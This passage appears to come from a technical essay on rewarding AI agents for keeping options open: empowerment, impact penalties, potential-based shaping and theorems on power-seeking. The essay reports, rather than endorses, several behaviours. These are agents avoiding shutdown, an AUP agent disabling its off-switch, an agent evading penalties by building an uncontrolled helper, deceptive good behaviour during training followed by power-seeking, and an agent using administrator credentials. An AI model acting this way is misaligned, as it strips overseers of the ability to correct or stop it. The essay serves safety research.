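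For a deadline to make the agent enter, it has to end the bonus as well as the opportunity. If only the prize disappears after ten steps, the agent stays in the hall and keeps collecting its bonus. An unpredictable ending doesn't make the agent enter at the last minute either, because it never knows which step is the last. A 10% chance of everything ending after each step acts like heavier discounting. It raises the bonus weight above which the agent never enters from 0.05 to 0.095, so an agent with a weight of 0.1 still stays out.

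### A single charge for lost options

Now suppose the designer penalizes the agent by $b$ for each bit it loses, at the moment of the loss. Entering A is worth $1-2b$ and waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent enters if $b$ is below 0.5. This threshold is ten times higher than before, and the same factor separated the stepwise baseline from the other baselines for relative reachability. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes a change when the agent makes it.

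With a one-time penalty, the agent acts for any prize larger than $2b$, however patient it is. With the bonus on every step, the prize must exceed $2b/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The one-time penalty can still make the agent refuse to act if the designer sets it too high. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, plans to test a penalty on moves into states with low empowerment, and expects a heavier penalty to make robots safer but slower to learn.

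Treating gains and losses consistently also matters. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. It received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so each lap earned it more reward. An agent that received a bonus for every option it gained, and no penalty for those it lost, could similarly accumulate reward by repeatedly closing and reopening a door.

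### Potential-based shaping

Klassen's slides are about a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which traces such faults to one cause. Shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged if the extra reward has the form mentioned earlier,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

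The agent gains each later state's potential, $\Phi$, when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential affects the total.

If the potential is empowerment, the hall has a potential of 2 and each room has 0. Entering A gives an extra reward of $0.9 \times 0 - 2 = -2$. Each step of waiting gives $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$, and waiting forever totals $-0.2/0.1 = -2$. Because the two totals are equal, only the prize affects the choice, and the agent goes in. Delaying entry by one step discounts the $-2$ to $-1.8$, but the $-0.2$ for waiting cancels that gain.

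The table compares the schemes, with every extra reward multiplied by $b$.

| Extra reward | Enter A now | Wait one step, then enter | Wait forever | Takes the prize if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1$ | $0.9$ | $0$ | always |
| Bonus on every step | $1$ | $0.9 + 2b$ | $20b$ | $b < 0.05$ |
| Single charge for loss | $1 - 2b$ | $0.9 - 1.8b$ | $0$ | $b < 0.5$ |
| Potential-based | $1 - 2b$ | $0.9 - 2b$ | $-2b$ | always |

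Rewarding changes in options instead of their level therefore removes most of the incentive to hoard, and discounting the change correctly, which makes the reward potential-based, removes the rest. But the agent with the potential-based reward would give up all its other options even for a prize of 0.001.

No cleverer bonus avoids this problem in general. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the task reward, potential-based rewards are the only additions that are safe in every environment. Any other addition may lead to worse policies for the task unless the designer knows more about the environment. If a bonus makes a fully trained agent protect options it would otherwise give up, the agent must earn less task reward, and the designer can only try to ensure that the options are worth that loss.

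The theorem requires that the discount factor in the shaping reward be the agent's own, and that a state have the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. If there is no discounting, the lecture notes *Inverse RL* make a special case of the state in which an episode ends. Episodes of fixed length also need care. If the agent in the hall has ten steps and the potential is still 2 when time runs out, staying to the end gives it an extra $0.9^{10} \times 2b \approx 0.70b$, and it will refuse the prize if $b$ is above 1.43. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode.

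Shaping still affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. With empowerment as the potential, the agent starts with higher value estimates for open places and corrects them as it learns. This might suit a designer who wants empowerment only as an aid to exploration, as in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee that potential-based rewards provide.

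### Where empowerment maximisers settle

When an agent has no task, the bonus it receives at each step becomes its whole objective. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over all the states it visits. The paper compares this policy to a hiker who climbs to a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there because taking one trail would mean giving up the others.

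In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated empowerment maximiser in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Moving or waiting used up energy, and an agent with no energy could never move again. The empowerment maximiser looked five steps ahead and preferred the middle of a room, where it could reach the most squares. When its energy was low, it went to the food and then returned to the middle. It repeated this indefinitely and visited only a small part of the grid. In another test, an empowerment maximiser balancing a pole on a cart kept the pole close to upright.

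The researchers were comparing empowerment with their own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle. An agent following this principle tries to take as many different paths through actions and states as possible. On each step it earns

$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s,a)$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second is the entropy of what happens next. The agent maximises the discounted total, so it values places with many available actions, but it gets reward only if it keeps using them. In the four-room grid, with $\beta = 0$, the occupancy agent stored energy and eventually visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to food. On the cart, it swung the pole from side to side.

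An agent like this may give up options carelessly rather than hoard them. Suppose the agent in the hall gets locked in whichever room it enters, where its only action is to wait. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and entropy measured in natural logarithms, the occupancy agent has a 23% chance of entering a room on each step, split equally among the three. It locks itself in after four or five steps on average, and it ends up in the room with the prize only one time in three. If $\beta$ is positive, the agent can also be drawn to places where things happen at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this in a noisy room where the agent's actions had no effect, although more far-sighted agents spent less time there.

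Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, also report that empowerment maximisers keep to a relatively small set of states and actions. An agent rewarded for variety will unsurprisingly vary its behaviour more, so these comparisons are more useful for learning where empowerment maximisers settle than for judging which principle is better.

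An empowerment maximiser's tendency to settle in one place depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed food in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid. The agent couldn't tell whether a corner had food without going there. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners, while the empowerment maximiser found one food source and stayed nearby. But the corners were eight moves apart and the empowerment maximiser looked only five steps ahead, so from one corner it couldn't take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation. Their result doesn't show that an empowerment maximiser with a longer horizon would also stay near one food source.

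### Combining empowerment with a task

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, studied agents that also have somewhere to go. They restrict the empowerment calculation to ways of choosing action sequences that do well enough at the task on average:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s, A_1,\dots,A_n)] \ge \bar Q_s$$

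Here $Q$ is the task reward the agent can expect if it takes the sequence and then follows the best route to the goal, and $\bar Q_s$ is the minimum it must achieve. In practice, the researchers set a weight $\mu$ on the task instead of choosing a minimum for each state. At $\mu = 0$ the agent pursues only empowerment, and at a high enough $\mu$ it takes the best route to the goal.

Pursuing a goal leaves an agent with fewer options. In a nine-by-nine grid with a two-step horizon, average empowerment was 1.93 bits at $\mu = 0$ and fell almost to 0 as $\mu$ increased, because few sequences of moves lie on a good route. The loss was greatest where the agent had to be precise, such as close to the goal.

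In another grid, the shortest way to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, and every step before reaching the goal carried a penalty of 1. At $\mu = 0.03$, an agent on this route stopped at the tunnel's entrance. At 0.04, it stopped one square inside. At 0.17, it reached the goal from anywhere in the grid. Unlike the agent in the hall, this one could stop partway, at the point where the loss of control outweighed the progress.

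The agent seems to stop partly because of how it plans. It rates each square it could move to by the square's empowerment plus $\mu$ times its task value, and the task value assumes that the agent will head for the goal a few steps later. Waiting at the tunnel therefore looks like only a short delay. The agent repeats this calculation at every step and keeps waiting, without ever accounting for the total penalty of waiting forever, which grows by 1 per step without limit.

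Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that the stopped agent behaves as if its goal might change, and that its position could be a good one if it did. They tested this by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, an agent that had set out on a longer route around a tunnel did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, because the goal moved in every trial. When the goal stays in place, the longer route only adds steps. They also chose $\mu$ by hand, whereas in the model where an assistant learns its goal later, the weight on options comes from the chance of receiving news.

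An agent can sometimes keep its options open while giving up little reward. In a grid with two goals, the agent could reach one by crossing a penalty square and the other by crossing squares where it was likely to slip. At $\mu = 10.2$ it took the slippery route, as an ordinary reward maximiser would. At $\mu = 6.7$ it crossed the penalty square to keep control of its movements. In both cases it first followed a central path that led towards both goals, and didn't choose between them until it had to.

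### Building and guarding options

An agent that hoards options can still be active. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a small, Minecraft-like world of earth blocks that they could pick up, place and destroy. On each turn, an agent simulated 1,000 random 15-step action sequences from each position it could move to next, counted the different places they led to, and chose the position with the highest count.

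The researchers gave three agents the same objective but different bodies, and let each act for 1,000 turns:

- An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was. If it had dug down, it couldn't have got back up.
- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug a pit and used the earth to build staircases. In a typical run its empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which it stayed near the top.
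- A flying agent dug out and destroyed the blocks in the middle of the world, since they only got in its way.

The agent that couldn't climb is the clearest hoarder. Its empowerment was high partly because it could have dug down to many places below, but it never did, because it would then have been unable to reach the places above. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only places the agent could return from. This would exclude one-way trips, including the trip into A for the prize.

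An agent can also be idle because it is short-sighted. If every neighbouring position has lower empowerment than its current one, an agent that only compares neighbours will stay put, even if a much better position is a few steps further on. In the block world, random errors in the estimates sometimes moved the agent past such places. An agent that, like the hiker, maximised the discounted sum of its future empowerment would cross a stretch of low empowerment if empowerment was high enough beyond it.

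Threats to its options made the climbing agent more active. When a stream of lava cut it off from the larger part of its world, it usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed, without planning the whole bridge. Picking up the block and placing it each increased the number of places the agent could reach. In another world, lava gradually spread towards the agent. At first the agent responded little, because the lava blocked few of the places it could reach. Later, depending on the random samples, it built an island, dug tunnels or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. The agent received no reward for surviving, but death would have reduced its empowerment to 0 because a dead agent can't move.

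These worlds were tiny, and the agents knew exactly how they worked. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in much larger worlds, where agents had to learn from experience. Their method trains two policies together. One learns skills that give an estimate of each state's empowerment, as in Gregor and colleagues' method, and the other moves to states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy first and then switches to one of the skills.

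The empowerment-seeking policy moved a simulated four-legged robot to the centre of an arena and kept it there. When the researchers measured only control over a ball, the policy moved the robot to the ball. It also moved a robot gripper behind some blocks and held it there. The skills then used these positions, for example to kick the ball or knock the blocks in various directions. Ji and colleagues describe the policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. The agent does both because the training procedure makes it switch from one to the other, much as a deadline makes the agent in the hall open a door.

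In Crafter, a survival game with 22 listed achievements, the empowerment-seeking policy gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools and fought off zombies. Early in training, one agent built a shelter out of plants and tables. The agents typically unlocked seven or eight achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no task reward. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft complex things, so survival alone doesn't explain the tools. But the designers defined empowerment in Crafter as control over the agent's inventory, which gave the agent an obvious reason to collect things. They chose this definition partly so that the agent wouldn't learn to control its own hunger or injuries.

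The options an agent accumulates may not help it with a later task. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in a world with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward function revealed later, if the possible reward functions are spread evenly in all directions. If some kinds of reward are more likely than others, a state with high empowerment may give the agent no ability to adapt. In worlds with continuous states, empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit for a later task is arbitrarily small.

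## Does rewarding options make an agent seek power?

An agent rewarded for keeping its options open has a reason to control whatever could close them, including the people who control its access and can shut it down. But an agent with an ordinary task may have the same reason, since most tasks are easier with more money, more time and nobody able to interfere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that some means serve so many ends that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. To judge what a reward for options adds, we need to know how much power an agent would seek without one.

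### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent the goals as a distribution over reward functions and measure how well the agent could do from state $s$ on average:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

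Suppose the hall and each of the three rooms have their own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent receives on every step it spends there. An agent locked in room A gets only A's reward, which averages 0.5. An agent in the hall can choose the best of four places, counting the hall itself, and the best of four rewards averages 0.8. Entering a room therefore cuts the agent's POWER from 0.8 to 0.5.

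Reversible steps affect POWER much less. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. If the doors didn't lock, a patient agent would have almost as much POWER in A as in the hall.

Empowerment also ranks the hall above the rooms, but it can disagree with POWER. Suppose an agent has to walk down one of two corridors and then enter one of two rooms. In one building, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether it looks one step ahead or two. But if the left corridor and the right room each give a reward of 1, only an agent in the second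 building can collect both. POWER is higher in the second building because it includes rewards along the way.

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find. In their example, an agent with an astronomical number of actions has five possible final states, and it can reach two of them only by finding one particular action. With random rewards like those in the hall, its POWER is 3/4 when it knows how to reach three states and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. An agent can gain power by learning, without changing its environment.

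### Why most goals favour open options

In a modified version of the building, a new entrance opens onto two passages. The left one leads only to A, the right one leads to B and C, and every door locks behind the agent. The right-hand passage has more POWER, 2/3 compared with 1/2. Would an agent go right even if it doesn't value POWER?

If the rooms give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the passages give none, there are six arrangements. A gives the highest reward in two of them, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four.

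The proof generalises this count. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of everything on the left with those of a matching part on the right produces a function that makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, within every orbit, at least as many favour it as favour the alternative.

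The result holds at any discount factor if the larger side contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the smaller side and the agent has no other way into either side. Few real environments meet both conditions. A looser theorem applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It compares where an agent could end up and ignores how it gets there. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they can't leave. Researchers usually represent shutdown as such a state, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. For the same reason, most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man favour avoiding the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

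The theorem is also encouraging for safety in one way. Turner and colleagues point out that it suggests most reward functions favour not breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options.

It also doesn't predict that an agent will hoard options. In the original hall, staying put is best only when the hall has a higher reward than every room, which is true for a quarter of reward functions. For the other three quarters, the best choice is to enter a room at once and give up 0.3 of POWER. A capable agent with a random goal will therefore probably lock itself in somewhere, even though it probably won't want to be locked in A.

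Gaining POWER can even slow an agent down. Suppose one door leads straight to a passage with rooms B and C, and another leads to a lobby from which the agent can enter room A or continue into the same passage. Only the rooms give reward. For a patient agent, the lobby has more POWER than the passage (3/4 compared with 2/3). But if B or C is the best room, going through the lobby wastes a step, so for two thirds of random reward functions the better choice is the door with less POWER. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

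### Power as a means and power as the goal

Suppose a caretaker walks the hall. On each step the agent spends there, there is a 10% chance that he shuts the agent in an empty cupboard for good. The agent can prevent this by taking his keys.

If the door to A is open, an agent that wants the prize inside ignores the keys, because going in now is worth 1 and stopping for the keys would delay the prize. Suppose instead that the door will stay shut for the next ten steps. With the keys, the agent is sure to be free when the door opens, and the prize is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Without them, the caretaker might prevent that, so the prize is worth only 0.12. The agent therefore takes the keys, waits and collects the prize, after which it has no interest in the keys or the caretaker.

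Suppose instead that the agent earns a bonus of $b$ per bit of empowerment on every step. Standing in the hall forever is then worth $20b$ with the keys and about $9.5b$ without them. The agent therefore has a reason to get the keys whatever the prize is and whether or not the door is open, and no later event makes them useless to it.

An agent that seeks power as a means to another goal may also seek it indefinitely. For example, an agent that earns 1 for every step on which a vase is intact has reason to want the caretaker's keys for as long as he might knock the vase over. Designers can limit instrumental power-seeking by choosing goals that can be completed, but they don't have that option when they reward power itself.

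An agent's incentive to keep gaining options also depends on how the reward measures them. Empowerment is measured in bits, so an agent rewarded for it gains as much by going from 1,000 reachable states to 2,000 as from four to eight. POWER levels off because the best reachable state can't be worth more than the highest possible reward. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going from four states to eight raises POWER from 0.80 to 0.89, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.0005. An agent rewarded for its average ability at tasks of limited value therefore has much less reason to keep expanding than one rewarded for empowerment.

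### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that choose the best possible policy in a finite world they can observe completely. Trained agents don't meet these conditions, and Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved real systems will seek power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing the agent's settings, which may be a reward function or just a number, can redirect it. For example, a machine with a dial marked 1 to 6 might go left on 1 and right on every other setting. It optimises nothing, but five of its six settings send it right. In general, if each setting that sends the agent left corresponds to $n$ different settings that send it right, then at least $n$ times as many settings send it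 right as left. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that goes left on every setting.

This makes the result apply to more agents but imply less about them. An agent that picks its final state by rolling a die will more often end up on the side with more final states, so it counts as tending to seek power even though it doesn't respond to power.

The number of reward functions that lead an agent to keep its options open also depends on whether the agent chooses by immediate reward or by where it will end up. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game full of traps, the player has five actions. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four times as many reward functions as it will choose "down". But if the player would die without climbing down, an agent that cares where it ends up will choose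 "down" for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli think that an agent that cares where it ends up is both more useful and more worrying.

Whether a trained agent can be of the second kind depends on how well it explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave that first room, so no change of reward could have sent it elsewhere. A better algorithm could learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword in another, and swapping their rewards would redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect this way, and therefore expect agents trained with them to tend to seek power in the real world, though they label this step speculation.

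A trained agent's goal may differ from the reward its designers used. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would behave the same as one whose goal was to reach the end, until the coin was moved.

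Training does not constrain how such a goal values states the agent has never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can apply the swapping argument to those states. They consider the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If it can reach $n$ states that it could keep returning to, and it gives enough weight to the future, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters when $n = 3$.

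The true share can be far higher, because in this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward per step, so the agent prefers shutdown only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the best room's. With three rooms and random rewards between 0 and 1, that happens once in 4,000 draws. If the agent received the shutdown reward on every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, it would happen once in four. Much of the predicted resistance to shutdown therefore comes from how the model represents being off.

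Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with its training, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training. The second assumption seems the least likely to hold. A network that has learned to collect coins presumably applies some of what it learned in new places, rather than valuing them at random.

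Training might also strengthen misaligned goals rather than leave an agent's goals to chance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with misaligned goals that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The agent behaves well and earns high reward, which strengthens those goals. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. This argument doesn't rely on counting goals, but it does assume that the agent already understands its own training.

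Behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. The GPT-4o agent in Song and colleagues' experiment logged in with an administrator's details, although it was not rewarded for having options. It may have done so to get access that would help with its task, or it may just have filled in a form that it found.

### What the theorems leave open

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we should expect a superintelligent agent to do if we know nothing about its desires. He models the agent's desires by assigning a random value to every complete way the world could turn out, and calls a means convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than if it chose at random. Few of Bostrom's examples meet even this weak standard. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none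 towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

The biases can also be small. Suppose the agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and each of the four has a random value between 0 and 1. Averaging two values makes an extreme result less likely, so the coin toss is best about 29% of the time, and A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on the third bias, but he denies that having more choices amounts to having power in the ordinary sense. An agent that survives in a locked room has no choices left. An agent also won't pursue everything that would help it, because doing so has drawbacks. For example, an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

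Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the caretaker's keys promote getting the prize only when the caretaker might get in the way.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but disputes its implications. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that many agents would seek power to that extreme degree. Wanting something doesn't imply going to extremes to get it, just as most people want money but hardly any rob banks. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which falls far short of showing that they would disempower humanity.

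Thorstad also questions whether a claim about most reward functions tells us much about a particular agent. The agent acts on one set of beliefs about its rewards, and rearranged rewards matter only if its designers could easily have produced them by mistake. Someone who rewards an agent for reaching A has written one function out of an orbit of three. The other two favour B and C, but that doesn't make the agent more likely to go to either. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values favour something other than helping, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

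His most pointed example changes how the environment represents shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of three rooms or switched off, and each outcome has a random reward. Being off has the highest reward one time in four. Now replace the off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of 100 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The best of the 103 states is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so by the same counting argument, most agents would go there and never return. Either this is true, and designers have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

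A defender of the theorems can take the second horn. If an agent cares about things in the outside world, such as how many diamonds exist, then Dreamland and shutdown each offer it close to a single outcome, while staying active offers many. The conclusion then holds for agents with such goals, but it depends on an assumption about what agents care about as well as on the symmetry of the environment.

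It also matters how strongly an agent wants power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a country may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may also care a little about people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. This reassurance is weakest for an agent rewarded only for its own options, because it has no other value to restrain it, and people's welfare matters to it only when it affects those options.

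A key to only room B and a key to only room C suit different goals, so no useful notion of power ranks one above the other. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence becomes more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A key that opens every door is at least as good as either single-room key for any goal that involves the rooms.

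### What each objective does with a master key

Suppose somebody leaves a master key in the hall for a single step. It opens four more rooms, D to G, which the agent could not otherwise enter. If we count only positions, the objectives from earlier treat the key as follows:

| Objective | Effect of taking the key |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Gains 1 bit (from 2 to 3) |
| Future tasks, no baseline | Gains 0.45 in expected value on the next task |
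| Future tasks, with baseline | No effect |
| Relative reachability, losses only | No effect |
| Attainable utility preservation | Penalty of $1.33\lambda$ |

The future-task figures assume that the next goal is equally likely to be any of the eight places. With a baseline, the agent gets no credit for the new rooms because the reference agent can't enter them. AUP has one auxiliary goal for each of the seven rooms. Four of these goals rise in value from 0 to 0.9, a total change of 3.6, which AUP divides by a scale of 2.7.

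A penalty that counts only lost options doesn't reward power directly, but it can make power a useful means of avoiding the penalty. If the key also opens locked doors from the inside, an agent with such a penalty has a good reason to take it first. Entering A carries a relative reachability penalty of 0.70 without the key but 0.07 with it, because the agent can walk back out. At a penalty weight of 1.2, collecting a prize of 1 is worth 0.16 without the key and 0.82 with it, even after accounting for the step spent picking it up.

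AUP's resistance depends on the key being available only once. If the key is always available, an agent that does nothing for one step can still take it on the next, so rooms D to G are already worth 0.81 each to the agent. Taking the key now raises each to 0.9, and the penalty falls to $0.06\lambda$. The same one-step comparison that let some AUP agents disable their off-switch also lets an agent gain almost any power it could have taken later.

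### Power held by something else

All these measures track what one particular agent can do. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the bucket and swimming pool example, objected that a capable agent could evade them by building a second agent.

Suppose the agent in the hall earns its reward when the prize leaves A, whoever carries it. It builds a helper that will fetch the prize, take every key in the building and ignore all further requests. The agent can still reach the same four places, so no auxiliary goal has become easier or harder for it. Its penalty is therefore 0, although the helper may now control everything. If the helper's actions would change what the agent can do, the agent could design the helper to cancel the change, for instance by blocking the agent's way to rooms that had become easier to reach.

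A penalty on gains in attainable utility works against the simplest version of the trick, in which the helper obeys the agent. The agent can use such a helper to pursue the auxiliary goals, so its attainable utility rises. Only a helper that won't serve those goals avoids the penalty. A designer could respond by adding the agent's own task to the auxiliary goals, since a helper that pursues the task makes it easier to achieve. But ordinary progress also makes the task easier to achieve, so the penalty would discourage that progress as well as building the helper.

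Another response is to treat the helper as part of the agent and count everything the helper can do. This requires defining what qualifies as a helper, which is difficult. A robot that the agent built surely should qualify, but an agent can also start a program, copy itself, hire a contractor or persuade a bystander, and a definition that covers all of these will also cover a lot of harmless activity. Turner (2022), whose theorems suggest that a misaligned agent would very probably resist correction, doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

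AI companies also use written instructions to discourage models from acquiring power they don't need. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to be most willing to pause for human confirmation just before a destructive action. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out survival and the accumulation of resources as goals in themselves, and asked models to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. Unlike the objectives in the table, an instruction can distinguish a key that the job requires from one that it doesn't. But an instruction gives no number to check, and it works only as far as training has made the model follow it.

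### When empowerment maximisers meet

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has no reason to value anyone else's. Other agents matter to it because they make the results of its actions harder to predict. The agent whose pushes have 15 times the variance of the noise has 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour's movements add disturbance with four times the variance of the original noise, the ratio falls from 15 to 3 and the agent's empowerment to 1 bit. The agent could regain the lost bit by holding the neighbour still.

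*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports simulations built on this idea. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise on its own channel. The algorithm adjusts how the agents spread their effort until none could gain by changing its own allocation. Each agent then acts to increase its own empowerment, assuming the others will do nothing.

The simplest experiment joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one was much stronger, it usually swung itself upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent that held its partner down. Neither agent had a reward for dominating or cooperating, and their relative strength largely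 determined which happened. This result is worrying for people who expect to be weaker than the machines they work with, although two connected pendulums are very different from a person and a machine.

A second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With only that tendency, the flock lines up, and each agent loses most of its control over its own direction. When every agent also steered to maximise its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. No agent dominated another, and average empowerment stayed much higher than in the aligned flock. The choice of sensor may partly explain the split, because in earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach stayed together and flew the same way.

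The researchers then changed whose empowerment an agent maximised. When the right-hand pendulum acted to increase the left-hand one's empowerment, the left one could stand upright at many strengths where it would have failed alone, and a stronger helper extended the range. In a flock of 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others gave up their own freedom of direction: they lined up with one another while the leader flew the opposite way.

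## Can an AI help a person by increasing that person's options?

An AI assistant often has to help a person without being able to predict what they will do next, like the pendulum that kept its partner upright. The usual approach is to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and then pursue it, but an assistant that infers the wrong goal may get in the way. Rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment removes the need to infer a goal.

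Suppose a person is in a hall with three closed doors that are too heavy for them to open, but a robot can open them. The person can only stay in the hall, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. Opening one door raises this to 1 bit, opening a second raises it to 1.58, and opening the third raises it to 2. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore open all three doors, and the person can enter whichever room they like.

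### A substitute for the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed this as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. A robot following Asimov's laws would have to interpret words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani suggest three channel capacities instead:

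- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the person later senses. A robot that maximises it has a reason to protect the person and keep out of their way.
- Transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the robot later senses. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it.
- Robot empowerment is the ordinary kind, and gives the robot a reason to keep itself working.

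In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's way but couldn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and blocked it, because the person could then walk past, but only if they were close enough to the beam to use the gap. When the robot stood right next to the person, it lowered their empowerment by getting in their way.

Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding consistently to a person, even if it doesn't do what the person indicates. If the robot always goes to whichever of four places the person points at, transfer empowerment is 2 bits. It is also 2 bits if the robot always goes to the next place clockwise from the one the person points at. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such rules and use them as a simple language of gestures.

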